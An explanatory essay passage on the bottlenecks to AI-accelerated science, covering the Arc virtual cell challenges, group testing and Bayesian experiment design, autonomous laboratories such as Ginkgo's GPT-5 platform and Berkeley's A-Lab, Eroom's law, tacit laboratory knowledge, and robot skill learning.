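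LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, praises the attempt but concludes that the measures had substantial problems. pablormier, whose team came 14th with a lightweight model that trained in minutes, complains in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* that the field has no robust and biologically meaningful measures. The institute noticed the problems during the contest and added a prize for the best average rank over seven measures, which Altos Labs won. The main prize went to a team from the company BioMap Research, which had found that AI alone did not reliably beat statistics and fed simple statistics into its model.

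The 2026 contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), the organisers released no training set, though teams could train on any other data. The contest used six cell lines for which competitors had seen no gene-silencing data, and teams received only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes. The final score combined six measures.

DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) analyses the results of Arc's virtual cell competition, which came out in November. The gene-sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.33, and the next five teams all scored within 0.02 of FlowState. The leading teams whose methods are known all started from existing experimental results. They looked up what happened when the same gene was silenced in other cells, then adjusted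 the result for the new cell. They could do this because earlier studies of two common cell lines had silenced 298 of the 300 genes.

Illumina (2026) credits its victory to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of gene-silencing experiments in more than 200 cell lines. FlowState, which had no laboratory, cleaned and combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. Xaira Therapeutics, which came third, had a large model trained on 37 million cells but still combined its output with measured responses. Data on real interventions mattered more than the size of the model, and with careful thought, public data were nearly as useful as any private collection except the largest.

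The models were poor at capturing what makes a cell type distinctive. When experimenters silence the same gene in two cell lines, the measured responses have a similarity of about 0.55, but the ten best models in the practice round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said the models did not yet add much to a measurement from another cell line.

They also predicted far too many changes. In the practice round, silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others by a clear margin, but Illumina's model usually listed about 500. Even if it found all 44, more than 90% of the list would be wrong, and a biologist checking it would waste most of the tests. All the models did worse on the brain-tumour line, whose cells respond more strongly to a silenced gene than those of the other two lines in the final.

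A virtual cell can currently suggest which genes to silence first in a new kind of cell, provided that someone has already silenced them in another kind. It reduces the number of Perturb-seq experiments needed but cannot replace them.

### Why cells are harder

One difficulty is that nobody can measure the whole state of a cell. RNA shows which genes are active, but much of what a cell does next depends on its proteins, where they are and which ones chemical tags have switched on. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, from Turbine, a company that sells cell simulations, calls RNA a "fingerprint" of an internal state that nobody can observe. Reading the RNA also destroys the cell, so researchers never see the same cell before and after a change. They have to compare groups of cells and can easily miss a response that only some of them have.

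A protein chain usually folds into much the same shape wherever it is, but a cell's response to losing a gene depends on its type, its neighbours, its stage of growth and the time since the change. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs. At the contest's figure of about 1,000 cells for each change, testing every pair once in one cell type would take 200 billion cells, about 200 times the billion in the name of Illumina's atlas.

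Simulating a cell atom by atom can't fill the gap. A human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms, and a day lasts about 10²⁰ femtoseconds, so tracking every atom at each femtosecond of a day would take about 10³⁴ updates. A computer making 10¹⁸ updates a second, far beyond any existing machine, would need more than 300 million years. Biologists also have no equations for a cell's average behaviour comparable to those engineers use for turbulent air.

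In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford simulated *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They combined 28 models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, using more than 1,900 measured quantities from over 900 publications. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the bacterium takes to divide. Faster computers have since made speed a minor problem, but missing measurements remain a major one, because a human cell has about forty times as many genes and nobody has measured most of the rates a simulation of it would need.

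A virtual cell may still be possible. AlphaFold didn't need to simulate how a protein folds, and a learned model of cells may likewise find regularities that let it skip most of the detail. It would probably need far more experiments in which researchers change something and observe the effect, but robots can run many of those at once.

### A test that a virtual cell could pass

The Arc Institute asks whether a model can take the place of a real Perturb-seq experiment. To answer that, one needs to know how well a second real experiment would do, because two runs of the same experiment never agree exactly. The organisers could run each experiment twice and compare three errors, all measured against the first run: the error of the model, *E*(model), the error of the second run, *E*(repeat), and the error of simply copying the response from the most similar cell line that someone has already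 tested, *E*(copy). Then

score = (*E*(copy) − *E*(model)) / (*E*(copy) − *E*(repeat))

is 0 for a model that adds nothing to old data and 1 for a model as good as another experiment.

A score near 1 would be convincing if the teams had submitted their predictions in advance, if the cells came from a tissue unlike those in the training data, and if the list included many genes that nobody had silenced in any cell. The score would also have to stay high for the responses that differ between cell types, since shared responses can produce a high average. Turbine advises testing models on their final use. For example, one team could choose drug targets using the real experiment and another using the model. If the second team's targets worked as often in living cells, the model would be useful whatever its score on RNA.

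Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict one kind of measurement, the RNA of cells in a dish some days after a change. Models of tissues, animals and patients would each need their own test. The institute hopes to use virtual cells where experiments are hardest, such as in rare cells that won't grow outside the body. There the model would have to extrapolate, and nobody could repeat the experiment. Biologists could still check the model on a few of these cells, though this would be very expensive.

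## Choosing better experiments and running more of them at once

Researchers who can't compute an answer have to run experiments, but they can choose experiments they will learn more from, and they can run more of them at once. AI should help most with choosing, since that takes only thought. Running more experiments at once takes equipment and people, and it saves time only when the experiments don't depend on one another's results.

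### How much an experiment can teach

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley described how to compare experiments by the information each one should give, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives the modern definition. Uncertainty about a question, *H*, depends on the probability *p* of each possible answer:

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The expected information from an experiment is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

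Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. If all are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits of information. When the chemist tests a single compound, the bacterium survives 999 times out of 1,000, which rules out only that compound, so the expected information is 0.011 bits. When the chemist mixes 500 compounds and tests the mixture, either result leaves 500 candidates. This gives exactly 1 bit, which is 88 times as much as testing one compound and the most any yes-or-no test can give.

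The chemist can find the compound in ten tests by repeatedly halving the remaining candidates, but has to see each result before mixing the next batch. Pooling the compounds in advance lets all ten tests run at once. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 in binary, as with the eight blood samples earlier, and makes ten mixtures, one for each digit, containing the compounds that have a 1 there. Each result gives one digit of the active compound's number, 1 if the mixture is active and 0 if it isn't.

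| Method | Tests needed | Rounds, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | up to 999 | up to 999 |
| Every compound separately, all at once | 999 | 1 |
| Halving | 10 | 10 |
| Ten pools at once | 10 | 1 |

Guaranteeing an answer takes at least ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of results, too few to tell 1,000 compounds apart. Careful design cuts ten rounds to one without adding a test. More generally, Aldridge (2012), in *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback*, showed that the same lower bound on the number of tests applies whether or not the tester can use earlier results to choose later pools.

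### When pooling fails

The ten pools work only if exactly one compound is active. If compounds 5 (binary 101) and 2 (binary 010) are both active, the last three pools all test positive, and the chemist wrongly concludes that compound 7 (binary 111) is the active one. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so finding two active compounds takes at least 19 tests and a more complex set of pools.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett's *Group Testing* (2019) traces group testing to Robert Dorfman, who suggested in 1943 that the American army mix recruits' blood samples when screening for syphilis. If 1% of recruits are infected, testing them in pools of 11 and then retesting everyone in a positive pool takes about 80% fewer tests than testing each recruit separately. Amin Coja-Oghlan and colleagues later proved that for large populations with few positives, two rounds of well-designed pools can come very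 close to the theoretical minimum number of tests.

The army never used Dorfman's scheme, reportedly because the test became unreliable when a laboratory mixed as few as eight or nine samples. Random errors are easier to handle than dilution. If a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so the chemist needs at least 19 tests instead of 10. But the laboratory can still run them all at once, so random errors increase the number of tests more than the number of rounds.

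Interactions between compounds are a bigger problem. One compound may block the active one, two compounds that are harmless alone may together kill the bacterium, and 500 compounds in one dish may poison everything. Chemists can sometimes get round this by labelling the compounds. In a DNA-encoded library, each of millions of compounds carries its own DNA tag. Chemists mix them all with a target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick, and read the tags that remain. In Perturb-seq, the gene-silencing experiment used to test virtual cells, the laboratory similarly reads each cell's RNA to find out which gene it silenced there.

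The calculation also needs a list of possible answers and a forecast of what each experiment would show if each answer were true. If none of the 1,000 compounds works, researchers learn only that the list was wrong. Similarly, before 2012, simulations at the National Ignition Facility were too inaccurate to show researchers which experiment to run next.

### Letting a model pick the next test

Chemists often want to find the best recipe, not just one that works. They may have to set the temperature, the time and the amounts of six ingredients, and each trial gives a score. In active learning, a model trained on the trials so far predicts the score of every untried recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks a recipe with a high predicted score or a very uncertain one, someone makes it, and the model learns from the result.

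Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured the saving. They define the acceleration factor as

*AF* = tests the comparison method needs to reach a given score / tests active learning needs

The median factor was 6, and the factor tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. In one study of 2,121 catalyst recipes, active learning found the best performers with up to 20 times fewer tests.

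Most of the studies compare active learning with choosing at random. Random choice has a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the best 1% within 69 tries, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5, and a sixfold saving would cut that to about 12 tries. But a good chemist doesn't choose at random, and few studies include a human competitor. Most also test the program on tables of old results instead of running new experiments, so it can pick only recipes that somebody has already tried. The saving over a skilled researcher is probably well below sixfold.

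The factor also measures the reduction in tests, not in days. Suppose a random search takes 600 one-day tests and active learning takes 100. A laboratory that can run 600 tests at once finishes the random search in one day, while active learning takes 100 days if the program waits for each result before picking the next test. Active learning saves time mainly when testing capacity is limited, or when the program picks tests in large batches, which makes each choice somewhat less informed.

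### Finding the rules of invented worlds

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test of whether an AI system can find out why something works, which is harder than optimising a recipe. The agency built five virtual worlds, loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each had about five rules unlike those on Earth, and three to six instruments. An AI system called Albert had up to 24 hours in each world to work out the rules. One part of Albert proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which experiment to try, and a third ran it.

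With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some were not found by any model. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, and both companies have since released stronger models. The scoring was generous because it took the best of three runs and didn't penalise wrong rules.

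These results are good evidence that AI can discover rules it has never read about by planning its own experiments. They are weaker evidence about how many experiments a good thinker needs, because ARIA scored the rules found and didn't limit the number of experiments in this task. Albert also tested one hypothesis at a time, which is quick when a virtual instrument returns results immediately but would mean waiting after each test in a laboratory.

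In a separate task, Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material, and each trial did lower its score. Letting it write programs, or remember good strategies from earlier attempts, helped surprisingly little.

### Where volume worked

The Human Genome Project shows how running more experiments at once can speed up research. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, and finished in 2003. About 20 centres in six countries could divide the work because each could read its own stretch of DNA without knowing what the others had found. They spent most of the 1990s on maps, instruments and methods, then took the draft from about 10% of the genome to about 90% in roughly 15 months.

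The cost of sequencing one genome then fell about 200,000-fold, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute. Much of the fall came from newer machines that read millions, and later billions, of fragments at once.

Even in genome sequencing, collecting more data of the same kind helped only up to a point. About 8% of the human genome consists largely of long repeats, and short fragments from them look so alike that nobody could tell where each belonged. Researchers filled this gap only in 2022, with instruments that read much longer stretches of DNA.

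### Eroom's law

Drug companies increased their volume too, with much worse results. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and robots began testing hundreds of thousands of compounds in a single campaign. But in 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

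They suggested several causes, including stricter regulators and the difficulty of improving on older drugs that already work well. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley added an explanation based on predictive validity, which is how well an early test forecasts a drug's effects in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between test and outcome by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times more compounds.

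A simple model shows why. Suppose the true merit of compounds follows a bell curve, and the chemist tests *N* of them and picks the one that scores best. If the test's correlation with true merit is *ρ*, the average merit of the chosen compound is *ρ* × *m*, where *m* is the average merit of the best of *N* compounds and merit is measured in standard deviations above the average. Because extreme values are rare, *m* grows very slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 compounds to 4.86 for a million. The table gives the average merit of the chosen compound.

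| Correlation of test with outcome | 1,000 compounds | 10,000 compounds | 1,000,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.75 | 2.43 | 2.89 | 3.65 |

If a test's correlation with the outcome it is meant to predict rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the improvement is worth as much as testing ten times as many compounds. A rise to 0.75 is worth as much as testing a thousand times as many. Speeding up a poor test mostly finds compounds that pass the test but do not have the desired effect.

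Scannell thinks drug companies have already used their best tests on the diseases those tests suit. Tests on bacteria in a dish predict quite well whether an antibiotic will work in a patient, so companies found good antibiotics and moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which they have no comparable test. This explanation fits the record but is hard to prove, because nobody can measure how well a test predicts results in patients until many drugs have gone through trials in people. The decline in new drugs per dollar of research also stopped around 2010, perhaps partly because cheap sequencing helped companies choose better targets. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence supported their target.

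AI could therefore do more for medicine by finding better tests than by running existing ones faster. Inventing such a test is partly an intellectual problem, but confirming that it works requires results from patients, and trials take years to enrol and follow them.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2025 and 2026

Autonomous laboratories combine active learning with the capacity to run many experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which software summarises what is known and selects the next experiments, and machines carry them out and return the results. Mistakes are more serious when software controls machines than when it only writes text, because a wrong command can break an instrument or waste scarce material.

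Most of the reported gains are in routine work. RoboChem, a Dutch system, can work out in a week good conditions for making 10 to 20 molecules, which would take a student several months, according to *Materials Informatics* (2026). *The Mobile Robotic Process Chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one mobile robot tending several reactors around the clock could do 12 times as many reactions a week as a human chemist. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a set of four robotic modules that made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals while searching for the best recipe for each of six colours.

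The largest project of this kind joined OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the model looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method uses the contents of broken-up bacteria, plus DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells, robots filled the wells and measured the results, and the model used those results to design the next batch.

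The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six months, mostly in six successive rounds of about 1,700 to 7,800 mixtures each. The cost of a gram of the test protein fell 40%, from $698, the best published figure, to $422, and the yield rose 27%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the decisive part took three rounds and two months.

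The gain is real, but it didn't come from GPT-5 alone. From the fourth round on, the model had a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Before that round, Ginkgo's staff had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Results jumped after all these changes, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The recipe also didn't work for every protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, they could detect only nine.

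Smith and colleagues usually let the reactions run for 20 hours. Six rounds of that length add up to five days, but the project took about 180 days. Much of the remaining time must have gone on running plates one after another, obtaining new ingredients and fixing the process. For example, the first round gave very uneven results until staff changed the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately. A laboratory with more machines and better-prepared supplies could presumably have gone many times faster before reaction time became the limit.

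Other systems also use results to choose the next experiment, on a smaller scale. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden updated a robot scientist called Eve, which now proposes questions about baker's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results, according to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026). Google has built a system that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. 张 reports that it once appeared to have found a better molecule, but comparison samples showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. The comparison samples used some of the testing capacity, but without them the system would have based later rounds on a false result.

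### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes inorganic crystals by mixing and baking powders, shows that experiments can be done faster than their results are properly checked. In November 2023 its builders reported that robots and software had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempts. Software chose the recipes, and other software judged success by fitting X-ray patterns of the products.

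Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ordered crystals. They also argued that a good match between an X-ray pattern and the expected crystal proves little unless someone checks whether a known material, or a mixture of several, matches as well.

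Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the software that predicted the materials, not necessarily new to science. The two sides still disagree, partly about definitions, because the A-Lab team counts a crystal with partly mixed atoms as a success. But the most important original claim, that the lab had rapidly discovered unknown materials, didn't hold up.

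It took more than two years to settle what the A-Lab's 17 days of experiments showed. According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), the lab now iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop it until a student logs in. Unless checking also gets faster, much of this speedup will just add to a backlog of unconfirmed results. AI could shorten the backlog, because fitting X-ray patterns and searching old papers are cognitive work.

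A slower study from November 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues), gives a better idea of how often predicted materials are real. The team melted together the ingredients of 34 predicted compounds. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, and ten formed with atoms mixed. A model that estimates the risk of mixing from the chemical formula alone had put it above 50% for nine of those ten, so the team could have skipped those nine. The model would not have flagged most of the targets that separated into several substances.

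Success rates elsewhere range from 0 in 15 to 15 in 16. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the group with 15 successes did well because it chose targets from a chemical family that chemists understand. A faster furnace wouldn't have given it that advantage.

### How many rounds must follow one another

Faster thinking can shorten planning and analysis, and more machines can shorten the queue for tests. But a project still takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the time one round takes. In the Ginkgo project this minimum was about five days. Six rounds of a six-month mouse experiment would take three years.

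Researchers may need only a few rounds of experiments when they can list all the options in advance. The ten pools needed one round. In 2019 Zijun Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for choosing the best of several treatments when each trial is noisy. Someone who can adjust only a few times does almost as well as someone who adjusts after every trial. The number of rounds needed grows as log log *T*, where *T* is the number of trials, so a million trials need roughly four or five rounds.

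Running experiments at the same time is much harder when the result of one determines what the next should be. A laboratory can still finish in fewer rounds by running the tests that every possible result would call for. If a project has ten steps and each can come out in two ways, the laboratory could run the test for step one, both possible tests for step two, all four for step three, and so on, for a total of 1,023 tests in one round. If each step can come out in ten ways, the total is over a billion. In that case, a laboratory able to run about 1,100 tests at once could cover only four steps per round, so a thousandfold increase in capacity would make the project about four times faster.

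A better thinker could do more with the same capacity by skipping the tests that would follow unlikely results. If it could narrow ten possible results to two at every step, 1,023 tests would again cover all ten steps. But this works only if the laboratory can prepare later tests without the products of earlier ones. A study of a genetically altered mouse's grandchildren, for example, can't begin before the mouse is born.

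Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments typical discoveries need, but researchers could estimate it. Autonomous laboratories log every experiment, so a team could mark which ones relied on an earlier result and find the longest chain. The length of that chain would be an upper limit on the rounds needed, since people may have worked in sequence out of habit or because they had only one machine.

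Experiments would give a better answer, and ARIA's invented worlds would be an inexpensive place to start. Organisers could give an AI 1,000 experiments in each world, make it use them in 1, 3, 10 or 100 rounds, and repeat the test with stronger and weaker models. If stronger models found the same rules in fewer rounds, better thinking would be reducing the need to run experiments one after another. A laboratory such as Ginkgo's could then test 30,000 real chemical mixtures in 3, 6 or 30 rounds, with the same ingredients and model each time. If 3 rounds did as well as 30, adding machines could keep shortening this kind of work until it took only about three times as long as a single reaction.

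## Hands-on skill and knowledge that was never written down

Running an experiment takes skill as well as a good plan, and people who have the skill often can't explain it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the example of cycling. Cyclists balance by turning the handlebars slightly towards the side they are falling, but most don't know they do it, and a beginner who memorised the rule would still fall off. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in 1966 summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". AI models have learned mainly from what people have written. If a technique depends on details that nobody wrote down, an AI that has read every paper about it may still be unable to make it work.

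### The laser that nobody built from a paper

*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, traces how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, two years after first getting one to work. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

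Collins interviewed scientists at seven British and five North American laboratories. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from people who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

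Little of what the papers left out was manual skill. Some of it was secret, because scientists wanted to prove they had built the laser but not help their rivals build one. Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found such electrodes impossible to machine. A second group filed theirs roughly to shape and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

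An AI could recover such details by experiment, but that might take many attempts. Suppose a paper omits ten details, each with two possibilities, and the laser works only if all ten are right. Trying one of the 1,024 combinations at random would give as little information as testing one compound out of a thousand. If the experimenter can see partial success, such as a more even electrical discharge, it may be enough to build eleven lasers at the same time, one for comparison and ten with a single detail changed in each. But the experimenter must first suspect the right ten details, and nobody had suspected that the transformer mattered.

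The Canadians had nobody to visit, so they built the laser by trial and error, although others had assured them that the principle couldn't work. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent it without reading anything, and a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. A lack of unwritten knowledge therefore looks more like a source of delay and extra attempts than a permanent barrier.

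Relying on unwritten skill can cause long delays. Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal from a thread coated with a very thin film of grease, which one of them applied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. Collins suggests that experimental reports include a little more information, such as how long the skill took to learn, so that others know whether to keep trying.

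Collins also makes a stronger claim, that an important part of tacit knowledge lies in society as a whole and that machines can't act on it as people do (Taber, 2013, reviewing Collins's 2010 book). In a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021), he compared science to learning a language or a culture. Language models are evidence against his claim about machines. His own example in 1974 was the letter *x* in algebra, because nobody could list all the rules for when two *x*'s mean the same thing. Nobody gave the models such a list either, but they learned the usage from examples and now prove hard theorems. A machine can evidently learn some things that people can't state as rules, if it has enough examples.

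### AI help for people at the bench

There are far fewer written examples of laboratory skill than of algebra. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models could make up for that. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks to learn a series of biology tasks. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

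Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could not rule out that AI made success 2.6 times as likely, or that it reduced the chance of success by three quarters. The AI group still got further, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The AI users succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other source, including every AI model, which suggests that people needed to see the work done.

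Lack of hands-on skill may not have been the only problem in the trial. The models often recommended the wrong materials, which is a failure of cognitive labour, and newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes. But AI helped novices much more on tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of computer-based problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

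AI does better when it works with people who already have the skill. In December 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a standard way of copying DNA in bacteria 79 times as efficient in laboratory tests. The same model found the cheaper recipe for making proteins in Ginkgo's autonomous laboratory, where staff dealt with the practical problems. These results are good evidence that an AI can improve a technique, but not that it could have set one up where nobody knew how.

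Models that understand video could supply some of what text leaves out. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this model finds the key moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. A similar model could compare a beginner's hand movements with an expert's and point out the difference. The novices in the trial could only describe their problems or send pictures. Instrument logs could also help. If both laboratories had recorded the electrical pulses of their lasers, comparing the working one with the failed one might have pointed to the transformer.

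### Robots that learn the skill themselves

An AI that controls a robot can learn physical skills by practising. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoid robots running the model moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the production line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which adds that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts or the speed. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, attributed the result to a few weeks of extra training and said that performance dropped little on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

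DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including moving liquids with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from 0% with the previous model to 93% for closing a toolbox and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

A 96% success rate on each step may be far too low for a laboratory procedure. A robot with that rate would complete a fifty-step procedure only 13% of the time, and would need about 98.6% on each step to complete it half the time. Retrying can fix some errors, such as dropping a bracket, but it can't rescue a contaminated dish of cells.

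General-purpose language models can also control robots, though much less reliably. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing the toy piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished the laundry.

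A robot's notes may matter more than its score because they can be copied. British laboratories learned to build the laser one visit at a time, but a company can copy a robot's notes, code or trained model to a thousand identical robots in minutes. All of them can then use what the first robot learned, although a robot with different hands may need to practise again.

Real robots are still slow. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, in a test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. Progress has been uneven. The leading system made no measurable gain on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then its odds of outscoring a reference model rose 21-fold in three months. On a separate test with real two-armed robots, success across 16 tasks rose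 from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

Two other tests suggest where the difficulty lies. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can do real tasks by supervising a controller that has already learned to move. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Cooks don't write down that you should hold a pot by its handles, because everyone knows it, but after someone told the model this in one sentence, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

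### Records that nobody kept

Much of what an AI would need to learn laboratory work isn't in any public record. Scientists mostly publish experiments that worked. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a model on old laboratory notebooks, which included failed attempts to grow crystals. With ingredients that nobody had tried, the conditions it recommended produced crystals 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose. Records of failed experiments are therefore worth collecting, and scanning notebooks is cheap compared with repeating the experiments.

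Companies also keep their factory machine settings secret. An AI working inside one company could read that company's settings, but it couldn't combine them with a competitor's unless both companies agreed.

Nobody has recorded most of what hands feel, such as how hard a technician presses a pipette or how tight a screw should be. This gap may matter less than engineers expected. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who designed test tasks for humanoid robots, thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he says the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. Its staff steered a robot through each task hundreds of times and trained a model on the recordings.

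Such recordings accumulate slowly. In 2022 Google reported that 13 robots had taken 17 months to collect 130,000 demonstrations, or about 20 per robot per day. Newer efforts are much bigger. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI said that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At 40 hours a week per device, that takes at least 250 devices. If the operator and equipment together cost an assumed $50 an hour, the recording would cost $500,000 a week, which large companies can easily afford.

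However clever the AI, a robot can't record more than 8,760 hours in a year, so recording a million hours in one year would take about 114 robots running without a break. The six stations in the two-armed robot test manage 480 attempts a day, so a million attempts would take them almost six years. With 600 stations they would take three weeks, but someone would have to build, house and repair the stations. Better AI can reduce the number of attempts a robot needs. For now it can also speed up each attempt, because robots often have to wait for the AI to think, according to *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website. Once that wait is gone, the speed of the arm limits how quickly the robot can make each attempt.

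There are two ways around a shortage of robots. Robots can practise in simulation, which runs faster than real time, but simulators often model cloth, liquids and friction inaccurately. Companies can also record people, who already do billions of hours of manual work a year. If 100,000 workers each wore a camera for 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 200 million hours of video. That would help with common skills such as pouring and gripping, but much less with rare ones. A dozen laboratories that each use a technique four times a month could supply only 576 recordings a year. Even that might be enough if the laboratories agreed to film their work, since a few hundred demonstrations were enough for the peanut butter task.

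### Reproducing a technique from text alone

The clearest sign that unwritten knowledge no longer held AI back would be an AI-run laboratory that reproduced hard techniques using only published text. Researchers could test this with twenty techniques that human laboratories find difficult, all published after the AI's training ended so that it couldn't have read later advice about them. One laboratory would get only the papers, while a second, with the same AI and robots, would also get video and a telephone call with the inventors. The researchers would count every failed attempt in both.

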